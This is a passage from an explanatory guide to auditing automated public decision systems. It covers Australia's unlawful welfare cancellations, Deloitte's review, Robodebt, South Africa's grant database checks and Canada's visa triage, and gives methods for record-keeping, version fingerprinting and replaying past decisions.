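The software did not change, and officers did not start making the extra judgement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, traces this to a belief inside DEWR that the amendment only described existing practice. The memorandum explaining the bill to Parliament supported that belief, because it did not indicate that any process would change. But it also described a power not to cancel whenever cancellation was "not the appropriate response to the person's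 failure". A memorandum can help people interpret an Act, but it cannot override the Act's change from "must" to "may".

DEWR's policy team told the Ombudsman it had assumed the department's lawyers understood the automation. The lawyers had assumed the policy team understood the amendment, and said the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions". Services Australia asked about the missing "must" in April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, and described a meeting on its questions as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes, and the Ombudsman found no further objection from Services Australia in the files.

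The traceability table needs two rows for section 42AF(2), one for each version of the law. The business rules paraphrase the agencies' practice.

| In force | Requirement | Business rule | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 7 April 2022 | After persistent failures without a reasonable excuse, the Secretary must reduce or cancel the payment | On the third failure in the Penalty Zone, cancel if the officer finds no excuse | Cancels as soon as the officer records the failure | Does every cancellation follow a third failure and a finding of no excuse? |
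| From 8 April 2022 | In the same situation, the Secretary may reduce or cancel the payment | Unchanged; nothing about the new choice | Unchanged; no step for the new choice | Did an authorised person decide whether to cancel, after finding no excuse and before the payment stopped? |

The new version of the law fails its test in every case. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), records 985 unlawful cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people.

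Before each release, DEWR tested whether its code matched the business rules. It did, because neither had changed. The mismatch was between the business rule and the requirement, and DEWR could not show that it had tested whether those two matched. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that the legislation didn't support, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought they were unlikely to catch these cancellations because the agency assumed the automated step was lawful. Outside lawyers found the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July.

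Comparing outcomes would not have revealed the fault either. Under a rule that uses "may", the set of permitted outcomes R(x, s) contains both cancelling and not cancelling, so all 985 outcomes were permitted. They were still departures because nobody followed the procedure for choosing between the two. Joseph Accardi similarly alleged that a board with discretion over his case had never exercised it.

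The missing judgement would probably have changed many of the outcomes. DEWR later reviewed the cases and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that, by 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964, or 68 percent. The department that made the error reconstructed these decisions from old files, but its figure is the best available estimate of how often the discretion given by the word "may" would have changed the outcome.

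### What Deloitte found

In December 2024, DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the whole framework. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) covers whether policy, business rules and software delivered the framework consistently with the law, which risks needed urgent action, how the system compared with other large public systems, and whether its governance was adequate. Deloitte read the legislation, policies and technical documents, evaluated the software, and interviewed technical, policy and assurance staff. It had only a restricted view of the older code and could not check live data. It did not conduct the review under Australia's auditing standards.

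DEWR had already acknowledged three incidents, which it called IT defects:

| Identified, according to Deloitte | Fault | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two errors wrongly penalised people, keeping them in the Penalty Zone too long | 1,165 |
| February 2024 | The repair of those errors introduced a new one, which kept people in the Penalty Zone after a demerit had come off their record | 73 |
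| May 2024 | People entered the Penalty Zone before their capability assessment was complete | 88 |

That makes at least 1,326 people. Deloitte concluded that the incidents of July 2023 and May 2024 happened because the system's designers had translated the policy badly when they built it in 2018, not because of software bugs. The code ran as the designers intended. Deloitte called the result paradoxical, because it increased confidence in the system's technical stability and reduced confidence in the rules built into it. A programmer could have checked the code against the design for years without finding either mistranslation of the announced rule.

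Accounts differ on when the errors behind the July 2023 incident began and when they were found. Deloitte wrote that they had run undetected since 2018. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's timeline, DEWR's IT staff identified one in April 2020, and the department found the other in June 2021, after policy changes in December 2020. If the timeline is right, one error was not part of the original design, and DEWR knew about both for at least two years before it fixed them in August and September 2023.

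Deloitte declined to give assurance about the system's decisions, business rules or governance, mainly because no documentation traced the code back through the policy to the statute. Assurance is a statement that a system does what it should, so a reviewer can withhold it without proving any particular decision wrong. Programmers had bypassed the system's rules engine with hard-coded fixes, which left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code. The list of business rules mixed policy with instructions that only kept the software running. Deloitte also found no evidence that the system had ever had a function for discretionary decisions, or that anyone had switched one off.

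Nevertheless, Deloitte argued against suspending the whole framework, citing a detected error rate below 0.01 percent, compared with 5 to 6.5 percent for manual data processing. The number is that low only if each of about 640,000 people counts again every month for five years:

1,326 / (640,000 × 60) ≈ 0.0035 percent.

In most of those months, nobody decided whether to cut the person's payment, so there was little to get wrong. The count of 1,326 also leaves out the 964 people whose payments the system cancelled without the required judgement. A more useful error rate divides the wrong decisions of one type by all decisions of that type. For cancellations under section 42AF(2) after the amendment, this rate was 100 percent.

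According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), Deloitte later corrected the review's final report and disclosed in the revised version that it had used a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for what it called "traceability and documentation gaps". A language model can propose links between legal clauses and code far faster than a person can. But a plausible wrong link is worse than an empty cell, because it hides the gap the table is meant to expose, so someone still has to check the proposed links against both documents.

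### Why only the Ombudsman found illegality

Deloitte's contract excluded legal advice. Deloitte could report that the automated system was in "material conflict" with statutory requirements and that current practices risked producing unlawful outcomes, but it could not declare any cancellation unlawful. Australian law allows the Commonwealth Ombudsman to form the opinion that an agency acted contrary to law, and in August 2025 he did so for both agencies.

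The Ombudsman also had an easier question to answer. Deloitte was asking whether a huge and poorly documented program could be trusted in general. The Ombudsman could answer his question without reading any code, using the wording of one subsection before and after the amendment and the agencies' own statements that they had changed neither the process nor the software. His opinion is not binding, as a court's judgment would be, but DEWR accepted all seven of his recommendations.

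Auditors without legal authority can still report most of this. "The system cancelled 985 payments with no decision on whether to cancel" is a factual finding they can support from the records. A lawyer or a court would have to determine whether it makes the cancellations invalid.

### Compensation and the restart

In a second report, published in December 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman judged DEWR's approach to compensation neither fair nor reasonable. By then 604 people had received about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,450 each. People whom DEWR turned down had to find information from up to three years earlier to dispute an error the agencies had made, and DEWR's first letter to them did not include the date of the cancellation. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, but an average of 16 percent of people using the provider-run service. Because the step was missing for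 everyone, that disparity calls for a discrimination audit.

The pause was also an announced rule, and the agencies had trouble following it. In September 2024 DEWR extended the pause to cancellations under section 42AM, which applies to people who fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The system cancelled another 45 people's payments anyway. In February 2025, seven months after the pause on section 42AF(2) cancellations began, Services Australia was still sending a letter warning that one more failure could lead to cancellation. An auditor who relied on such letters would have recorded the wrong rule.

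DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations that concerned it. The government also announced A$44 million to fix the framework, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). In August 2026 the new Secretary, Simon Duggan, said in DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that paused powers would resume only when he was satisfied that processes and software would operate "as intended and in line with the law". Cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for people who refuse work resumed on 26 October 2026. The powers over persistent failures, including section 42AF(2), should return in the first quarter of 2027, according to the trade publication People Matters.

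Welfare groups on DEWR's reference group for the framework opposed the restart. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they argued that DEWR had not adequately shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They said more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled under the returning rules in the year before the pause.

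The software also misapplied section 42AM. The four weeks should run from the day a person is notified that she has to reconnect, but the software counted 28 days from the notice of her original failure, which gave her two fewer days. A test sentence must specify the start date, because the software would have passed a test worded only as "cancel after 28 days". Economic Justice Australia, one of the groups that signed the statement, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has noted concerns about section 42AM, but he investigated only the cancellations under section 42AF(2).

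The 2022 amendments required the Secretary to issue a digital protections framework covering natural justice, transparency, privacy and other safeguards. The framework did not exist when the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, and the Australian Council of Social Service said in October 2026 that it was still not in place. An auditor's list of documents should include those that the law requires but nobody has issued.

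### Robodebt

The framework lacked code for a requirement. Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that demanded repayment of supposedly overpaid benefits, had the opposite gap in its table, because its code contained a calculation that no requirement supported. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although the statute based each payment on what the person had earned in that fortnight.

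Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns him A$1,000 of income every fortnight, including the thirteen in which he earned nothing, so the program finds an overpayment that never happened. The software would pass a test against the scheme's own specification because it averaged correctly, but an auditor who traced the averaging step back towards the statute would find nothing there to support it.

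The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, as quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. It was, but a human officer who averaged incomes by hand would have broken the same law.

### Rules that require judgement

When a rule gives officials discretion, the auditor can check whether the right person used it, whether that person had the relevant facts, and whether the decision came before the consequence. The easiest test is to see whether the officer's screen offers an alternative. If an officer can only record "no excuse", and the payment then stops automatically, no officer can have exercised the discretion, so checking the screen once settles thousands of cases.

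A new button doesn't prove that anyone thinks before pressing it, so the pattern of decisions matters too. Imagine an office where officers considered 1,000 people for cancellation and spared none of them. If each person had even a 1 percent chance of being spared, independently of the others, the probability of that result would be

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. This would not prove that the officers had ignored their discretion, because they might have agreed on a strict approach, but the auditor should then ask for their reasons and check how long they spent on each file. The same test will be worth running on section 42AF(2) when cancellations resume.

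Software can sometimes take part in a discretionary decision, and Australian law already treats some computer decisions as the Secretary's own. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes in its guidance that the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies not to automate discretionary decisions without independent legal advice. The objection to the cancellations therefore went beyond the use of a computer, because neither the software nor any officer considered whether to cancel.

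Vague words raise a related problem. Section 42AF(2) depends on whether someone failed "persistently" and had a "reasonable excuse". "Persistently" is manageable because the Act refers to a separate legal instrument that defines it. Officers judge excuses using an open-ended list of factors that includes illness, domestic violence and unstable housing. The answer is clear for someone who was in hospital on the day of an appointment or who just didn't feel like going, but a late bus could be judged either way.

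The auditor can ask two people who know the law to sort a sample of cases independently, without seeing the outcomes. If both think only one answer was possible, a different outcome is a departure. If they disagree, or both think either answer was open, the auditor checks only the procedure. If the office has published a lawful reading of the vague word, the auditor can also hold the office to it.

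An operator could exploit this method by keeping its rules vague, since a rule that permits any outcome can't be broken. The audit should therefore report how many cases had a definite answer under the rules. Suppose the two assessors find that 300 of 1,000 cases did, and that 12 of those had the wrong outcome. The departure rate is 4 percent, because it should be calculated from the 300 cases the auditor could judge rather than all 1,000. The audit should also report the other 700 cases, because they show how often the rule doesn't determine an outcome.

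### Learned models

Some systems have no written rule to collect. A machine learning model computes a score from patterns in past data, and nobody, including its developer, may be able to state the rule in words. The operator can announce that a particular model makes the decisions. If M is that model and v its version, the announced rule becomes

R(x, s) = M_v(x, s).

An auditor can then check that every applicant went through the same model, but learns almost nothing about what the model rewards. To test anything else, the auditor needs more specific promises about the model.

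| Promise | Testable sentence | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Version | From 1 March, version 4 scores every application | Version 3 scored an application on 5 March |
| Permitted inputs | The model reads only the 12 fields on the published list | The software also passes the applicant's postal code to the model |
| Threshold | An officer reviews every application that scores below 600 | The system refused an application with a score of 590, and no officer saw it |
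| Stated accuracy | On last year's applicants, the model correctly predicted repayment in at least 95 percent of cases | A fair sample shows a significantly lower rate |

A list of permitted inputs should include fields that the software calculates from others, because "distance to nearest branch" can reveal much of what a postal code does. A threshold needs a rounding rule, or an applicant whose score of 599.6 appears on the screen as 600 may miss the review. If the model learns from each new case, the operator has to save a copy of it after every update.

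A promise of accuracy differs from the other promises because no single case can break it. A model that is promised to be right 95 percent of the time can be wrong about one applicant in twenty without breaking the promise. To test the promise, the auditor needs a random sample of cases and a reliable way to find out the right answer for each. In a sample of 400, a model with 95 percent accuracy should make about 20 mistakes. If it makes 32, its accuracy in the sample is 92 percent, and a model that met the promise would make that many mistakes or more in fewer than one in a hundred samples. If it makes 23, the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

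A lender may never learn the right answer for some applicants, since nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The promise in the table can then be tested only for people who got loans, and the auditor should reword it to cover only them.

A stated accuracy rate can also be true but useless. If 5 percent of tax returns are fraudulent, a program that never flags a return is 95 percent accurate. The promise is useful only if the operator separately states how much of the fraud the program finds and how many honest taxpayers it flags.

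## Collecting the records: versions, inputs and manual exceptions

Once the announced rule is in writing, the auditor has to find out what happened in each case. To check whether y = R(x, s), the auditor needs the outcome y, the inputs x and any seed s. The auditor also needs to know which program was running and whether staff changed its result. If the operator kept only the outcomes, the auditor can check almost nothing.

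### What to keep for each decision

| Record | What it should contain | What an auditor would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | The exact program, its settings and any model file | An unrecorded change of rule |
| Inputs | The data as the program read them, with their source and date | A decision based on wrong or outdated facts |
| Seed | The starting value, where it came from and a log of every run | A draw that someone repeated until a friend won |
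| Output | The program's own result, before anyone changed it | Faulty execution, such as a server that rounds differently |
| Override | Who changed the result, when and why | Special treatment of named people |
| Notice and action | What the office told the person and what it then did | An approved applicant whom nobody paid |

The program's output and any clerk's override need separate fields. If the override replaces the output, the auditor can't tell whether the recorded value came from the program or the clerk.

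The list is a small part of what Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, recommend. They took their approach from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process and seldom whether the outcome was right. A system is reviewable, in their sense, if its operator keeps the records that an outsider would need to judge the whole process, including what people did. They divide that process into four stages and twelve steps:

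| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure |

An auditor can use commissioning papers to help establish the announced rule. The six records in the first table come from the decision-making stage. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records from that stage show what actually happened, because day-to-day practice tends to differ from manuals and specifications.

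They also advise against recording everything. Huge logs are expensive, put people's privacy at risk and can make the useful entries hard to find. But they don't say which fields a given system should log, since that depends on who will read the records and why. For a regularity audit, a field belongs in the log if some kind of departure from the rules would be undetectable without it.

Gaps can also mislead an auditor. If a log contains every software error but no changes made by staff, an auditor will tend to blame the software.

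### Showing which program ran

An auditor who has read a program still has to show that it made the decisions. In 2003, an audit for California's secretary of state found that Diebold Election Systems had installed uncertified software on voting machines in all 17 counties that used its equipment. The state's certification was therefore no evidence about the programs the counties were running, though this doesn't mean that the machines miscounted any votes.

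Auditors can check whether two programs are the same by comparing their file fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short value that a standard function computes from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, making a different file with the same fingerprint is impractical. The auditor computes the fingerprints of the program under examination and the file on the operator's live server, then checks that they match. The auditor should run the calculation on the server or watch someone run it, because the operator could otherwise copy the expected value.

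Programmers write source code, but servers often run a compiled file that another program produces from it. In that case, the auditor has to compile the examined source code with the operator's tools and settings before comparing fingerprints. Some tools insert the current time into the compiled file, which changes the fingerprint even when the source code is identical. The operator has to switch this off first.

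The settings need fingerprints too, because changing them can alter decisions while the main program's fingerprint stays the same. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, for example, is a monthly payment to working-age adults with little or no income. According to *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), a judgment of the High Court in Pretoria, the government set the grant's income limit at R350 a month in April 2022 and R624 that August. A person with an income of R500 a month was over the limit in May and under it in September. A programmer could make that change by editing one number in a settings file.

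A match today doesn't prove which version was running last March. To check past decisions, the auditor needs the deployment log, which lists when each version went onto each server, and the change records, which name the people who requested, tested and approved each change. By comparing them, the auditor can find deployments with no change record, which are unapproved changes, and approved changes that were never deployed, which left the old rule in force. Suppose version 4 went onto nine of an agency's ten servers on 1 March and onto the last on 9 March. If the servers share the work equally, about a tenth of the decisions in between came from version 3, even though the change record gives 1 March as the start date for everyone.

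The best evidence of which version made a decision is a fingerprint that the system stored with the decision at the time. If there isn't one, the auditor should look for copies of the deployment log that the people who install software can't edit, such as old backups or the hosting company's records. An operator can remove most of the doubt by publishing a commitment to each version before using it.

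### Whether the case list is complete

Auditors usually draw their sample from a list that the operator supplies, and the cases missing from that list may be the irregular ones. Suppose an office decided 10,000 cases, and its director settled 100 of them by telephone, against the rules and outside the computer system. The official list contains the other 9,900. An auditor who replays 500 of those and finds no departures can say with 95 percent confidence that the departure rate on the list is below about

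3 / 500 = 0.6 percent.

The statement is correct for the list, but the office's real departure rate is 1 percent.

The auditor should therefore ask how the operator produced the list, and preferably write the database query or watch someone run it. A filter such as "status: closed" silently drops cases that applicants withdrew or staff reopened. If the system numbers applications consecutively, gaps can reveal deleted cases. Some gaps will be test entries or abandoned forms, and the operator should be able to show which.

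Cases that never received a number leave no gap. To find them, the auditor has to start from records that somebody else kept, such as the bank's list of payments, the post room's list of letters or the register of complaints. For example, the auditor can pick 300 payments at random from the bank's list and look for the case behind each one. If 1 percent of payments had no case behind them, the chance of missing them all would be

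0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

The outside source has to be one where the irregular cases would appear. The bank's list would show people the director approved by telephone, but not people the director refused. Complaints are a better place to look for those.

People who never manage to apply are on none of these lists. In April 2022, the South African government tightened the criteria for its grant and began accepting only online applications. Between March and April, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate hardly moved:

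10.9 / 15.8 ≈ 0.69 and 5.6 / 8.1 ≈ 0.69.

An auditor who studied only the decided applications would have seen a stable system, although it approved 5.3 million fewer people. Many of them may no longer have met the criteria, but others probably had no way to apply. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) cites official statistics showing that 21.4 percent of South African households had no internet access in 2023. The High Court found the online-only rule unconstitutional. When the government appealed, a judge doubted that the state could expect someone too poor to own a phone to apply online, as reported in *South Africa* (Damons, 2026).

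A procedural regularity audit can't count these people as departures, since the office made no decision about them, but it can report the fall in applications alongside the departure rate.

### Wrong and outdated inputs

A program can apply the right rule to the wrong facts. Let x be a person's real circumstances and z the data that the program read. The program computes R(z, s), although the person was entitled to R(x, s). Replaying the decision from the stored data gives R(z, s) again, which doesn't reveal the error. To find it, the auditor has to compare z with x.

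The auditor also needs z as it stood on the day of the decision. Suppose an agency refuses a man's application because a database lists him as employed, and a clerk corrects the entry a month later. An auditor who checks the database today will see that he is listed as unemployed but was refused, and may conclude that the software was faulty.

The South African grant is the best-documented example of the problem. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million people. The regulations require applicants to have "insufficient means", defined as not receiving income or financial support, with a limit of R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks this automatically by looking for the applicant in government databases, such as those for unemployment insurance, student aid and tax, and asking banks how much money the applicant received that month.

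In the High Court, both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government didn't update them regularly. People still appeared on them after losing a job or finishing a course. The government argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date. Twala called this absurd because the databases belong to the government.

It is much harder to say how many people SASSA wrongly refused. The applicants in the case cited a 2021 research report, according to which the unemployment data were more than one or two years old, suggesting a false rejection rate of 35 percent. That rate is an inference from the age of the data rather than a count of wrong decisions, and it appears in the judgment only as the applicants' argument. At the appeal hearing, they gave a database error rate of 33 percent, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts,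 2026).

Howson and colleagues went back to the people affected. They surveyed 900 people living below the poverty line who had missed the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024, and judged that an average of 76 percent a month had met the criteria. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026) sets the reasons SASSA recorded for rejections beside the respondents' actual situations:

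| Recorded reason | Share of rejections | Actual situation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative income source | 71.0% | Had sufficient means | 24.1% |
| Identity check failed | 10.6% | Had no valid ID | 2.5% |
| Registered for unemployment insurance | 6.0% | Received more than R624 from it | 3.3% |
| Registered for student aid | 4.2% | Received student aid | 0% |

An auditor could have suspected the last two reasons before interviewing anyone. The rule depends on whether a person receives money, but the recorded reason is that the person is registered with a scheme that pays it.

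The 76 percent covers only people the researchers chose because they were already poor and had already missed the grant, so it isn't an error rate for the whole system. Some of these people had trouble applying or getting paid, not with the checks. The student aid row is based on about 13 rejections a month. The researchers also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the court case. A neutral auditor could use the same method on a random sample of refusals, asking each person for payslips or bank statements from the month in question.

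Appeals should have caught many of these errors, but the regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so tribunals tested the same z a second time. The applicants told the appeal court that 99 percent of appeals failed, which they called a red flag. That failure rate doesn't show that the original decisions were right, because a tribunal that sees only the outdated data will usually reach the same result as the computer. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

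The bank check used more recent data. The Department of Social Development, which is responsible for the grant, called the check "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for assessing an applicant's means, Daily Maverick (2026) reported. The dispute was over its treatment of every deposit as income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit may be a loan or money that the applicant is holding for someone else.

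Twala held that "income" in the regulations means money that a person receives regularly from work or investments, and that "financial support" excludes occasional help. Suppose a woman with no job is refused because her sister gave her R700 to pay for a funeral. The refusal is correct under the government's reading, which puts her over the limit, but she qualifies under the court's reading. In that case, the software implements the rule incorrectly for everyone in her position.

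The records an auditor needs also depend on how the rule is interpreted. One monthly total per applicant is enough to check compliance with the government's version. To check compliance with the court's version, the auditor needs every deposit with its source and purpose, which intrudes far more on the privacy of millions of people.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government told the High Court that the narrower definition of income could add R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant. Until the appeal court rules, an auditor should count departures under both definitions. Refusing someone because of a job that ended two years ago is a departure under either one.

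The case also shows why an office should store the result of each check separately. When the databases and the bank disagreed, the bank check took precedence, but Twala found that the regulations gave officials unfettered discretion over other conflicts. If the file records only "refused", an auditor can't tell whether there was a conflict or who resolved it.

Even an approval didn't guarantee payment. Both sides agreed that between 10 and 15 percent of successful applicants went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed early technical problems and out-of-date bank details. A replay would approve all these people, as the original program did, and an auditor could learn only from the payment records that they weren't paid.

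### Exemption lists and overrides

Staff can change a decision about a person without changing the code or the case data. An override applies to one decision, while an exemption list applies to every future decision about the people on it and may not be recorded in their individual files.

A tax agency's audit software might skip 400 taxpayers on a "do not select" list. Some may belong there, such as people the agency is already investigating. The auditor asks whether the announced rule allows such a list, who may add names and what reason was recorded for each entry. The list's history matters more than its present contents, because if an official adds a cousin on the morning of the selection and removes the name that evening, today's list won't show the change. The auditor should then rerun the selection without the list to see who would have faced an audit.

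Overrides leave more evidence because the auditor can compare offices. Suppose ten offices each decide 1,000 similar cases, and staff across the country override the program in 2 percent of cases. Each office should have about 20 overrides, and chance alone gives a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4.

An office with 29 overrides is two standard deviations above the average. Any one office has about a 3 percent chance of reaching 29, but the chance that at least one of the ten offices does is more than one in four, so the figure isn't suspicious on its own. An office with 45 overrides is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in a million times.

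The excess may still have an innocent explanation. For example, an office next to a hospital will see more people with medical grounds for an exception, so the auditor should compare offices again within each type of case. If the excess remains, the auditor reads all 45 files and checks the stated reasons against the announced rule.

An office that reports no overrides is just as odd, since the probability of that is 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion. Staff may be changing outcomes without logging the changes.

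A normal total can also hide special treatment. Suppose another office has 20 overrides, but one of its ten officers made 12 of them. If all ten handle equal numbers of similar cases, the probability that any one of them would make at least 12 by chance is less than one in a million. Colleagues may be sending this officer the difficult files. If they aren't, the auditor should check who benefited and whether they share an address, an employer or a surname with the officer.

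### Staff steps in Canada's visa triage

Overrides begin with a program's output, but where officers make the decision themselves, the log may contain very little about how they reached it. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications from people overseas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared applicants' Reddit posts with two official documents about the system: an impact assessment (a risk questionnaire the department had to complete) and a review by the National Research Council.

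The software sorts applications into tiers by complexity and can decide by itself that an applicant is eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, and officers make every final decision. They don't know the software's rules or see its analysis, which should keep the software from influencing their judgement.

The two documents describe the software better than the officers' work. The research council's reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, a series of simple branches that a person can follow, and praised its documentation. They endorsed retraining the model every three months, so an auditor looking at a year of decisions would need at least four versions of it. But they assessed mainly the modelling, not how officers decide. Only nine of the impact assessment's 65 questions about risk require a long answer. The assessment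 mentions audit trails, change logs and a log of overrides, and notes repeatedly that many of these materials are not public. An outsider can learn that the override log exists, but not how often officers override the model.

Das and colleagues worked from published documents, so the department's internal records may be much better. An auditor with access to them should ask for the tier, the model version, the officer's name and any change to the eligibility decision. The auditor should also ask what the officer saw on the screen. Since 2018 the department has used a separate tool called Chinook, based on Microsoft Excel, which summarizes visa files. Immigration lawyers worry that some officers rely on the summary without reading the whole application. If the archive holds only the full application, an auditor may assume that the officer read a bank statement that never appeared on the screen.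 Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording how a system presents information to its users, which would show what the officer saw.

Refusal letters won't fill the gap if they use standard wording. One applicant on Reddit described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours, and had reported C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter said that his assets and financial situation were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". It gave no amount, so neither he nor an auditor could tell from the letter how much would have been sufficient, or whether another officer would have agreed. Any notes the officer wrote might contain the answer.

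### How auditors obtain the records

The simplest way to get the records is with the operator's consent. An operator that commissions an audit can open its systems the same day, but it can also decide what the auditor sees. Deloitte, for example, had only a restricted view of the older code when it reviewed Australia's welfare compliance system at the government's invitation. The contract should therefore name each type of record and give the auditor the right to copy it.

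The contract has to cover suppliers too, because an agency that buys a system may not hold its code or logs. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who couldn't find out how software had calculated a rental subsidy, because an outside company owned the system and treated it as intellectual property. They advise operators buying a system to secure the right to audit the supplier or to compel it to provide information.

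Ombudsmen, public auditors and regulators can often legally demand records without consent, but only within their remit. A person who believes a system has treated her unfairly can't make them investigate.

In a lawsuit, a court can order the other side to hand over relevant documents, but the records produced can depend on the procedure used. In the South African case, the government complained that the applicants had not brought a formal review, in which it would have produced a record of how it made the regulations. Twala replied that the government had had ample opportunity to explain itself in its written evidence. The findings about the databases rested on what both sides accepted and on statements from people whom SASSA had refused, which the government hadn't contradicted. This evidence was enough for the court, but an auditor couldn't calculate an error rate from it.

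Journalists and campaigners usually have to rely on freedom of information laws. These mostly cover public bodies and documents that already exist, and officials can often withhold personal data, trade secrets or details that would help people cheat. A narrow request, such as "the change log for the visa triage model from January to June", is harder to refuse than a broad one, such as "everything about the algorithm". Requesters can use a published impact assessment to find out which documents exist.

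People can also ask for their own records. EU data protection law gives them a right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them, and a separate, disputed right to an explanation. One person's file rarely reveals a pattern, but a few hundred people can pool theirs to look for one. Delays are likely because many organisations appear ill-prepared to meet their disclosure duties, as Cobbe and colleagues note.

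However the auditor seeks access, they should first ask the operator to stop deleting logs. If a system deletes logs after 90 days, another day of evidence is lost for each day spent negotiating access.

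## Reading the code and re-running past decisions

Once the auditor has collected the records, they can replay past cases. A replay covers only situations that have already come up, so the auditor also has to read the code to see how the system would handle others.

### A replay, step by step

Some cities announce their rule for school places precisely enough for an outsider to program it. Under the City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement*, relative proximity can decide who gets a contested place. The city takes the distance from the child's home to an alternative school and subtracts the distance to the school the family applied for. The child with the largest difference in metres gets the place. The city measures distances along its network of pedestrian and cycle paths, and the computer breaks ties at random.

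Suppose Ana lives 900 metres from the school and 1,500 metres from her alternative, and Bo lives 400 metres from the school and 700 from his. Ana's alternative is 600 metres farther away than the school and Bo's is 300 metres farther, so Ana gets the last place although Bo lives closer. Software that measured in straight lines across a bay might find 700 and 900 metres for Ana, a difference of 200, and 350 and 650 metres for Bo, a difference of 300. It would then give the place to Bo.

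To catch such a fault, someone who has not seen the operator's code writes a second program from the announced rule, using the requirements in the traceability table. A programmer who had read the original code might repeat its mistakes. The two programs may also get a clause wrong in the same way if the operator and the auditor use the same language model to write them.

Writing the second program also exposes ambiguities. Stockholm's English text refers to the "next nearest" school. For a family that applies to the third-closest school, this could mean the closest or the second closest. The city publishes examples of the calculation, so the auditor can test each reading against them. If both readings fit the examples, the auditor should run the program under each.

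The auditor then runs the recorded cases through the archived version of the operator's program and through the auditor's new program. Both have to run on an isolated copy of the system that can't send letters or payments, with the clock set to the original date, because ages and deadlines depend on it. Each case has three outcomes to compare: the recorded outcome, y; the outcome from re-running the operator's program, F(x, s); and the outcome from the auditor's program, R(x, s).

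| Does the operator's program reproduce the record? | Does the auditor's program agree with the record? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No departure found, though the inputs may be wrong |
| Yes | No | A mistranslation in the code, a mistake in the auditor's program or an ambiguous rule |
| No | Yes | A correction by staff, or a rerun with the wrong version |
| No | No | An override, data that changed after the decision, or faulty execution |

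Auditors also need to compare intermediate values, because two programs whose outcomes match this year may produce different ones next year. For example, both may refuse Ana, one because of her distance and the other because it has lost her address.

Someone then has to explain every mismatch. Many of the first ones will be the auditor's own errors. In an invented round of 12,000 pupils, the explanations might look like this:

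| Cause | Mismatches | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's program mishandled twins | 410 | 0 |
| The archive held addresses that changed after the round | 130 | 0 |
| The operator's code measured nine children's routes in a straight line | 60 | 60 |
| Staff moved pupils by hand, in 15 cases as the rule allowed | 25 | 10 |
| The rule has two reasonable readings | 15 | Undecided |

That makes 70 departures, or about 0.6 percent, and 15 cases that nobody can classify until someone settles the rule. Nine wrong distances moved 60 pupils because a wrongly placed child takes another child's place, and the displaced child may then take a third child's place at the next school. For the same reason, an auditor has to re-run the whole round, not just a few hundred pupils.

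The auditor should justify every adjustment to the second program by the announced rule, and log it. Otherwise, adjusting the program until the mismatches disappear will gradually turn it into a copy of the operator's.

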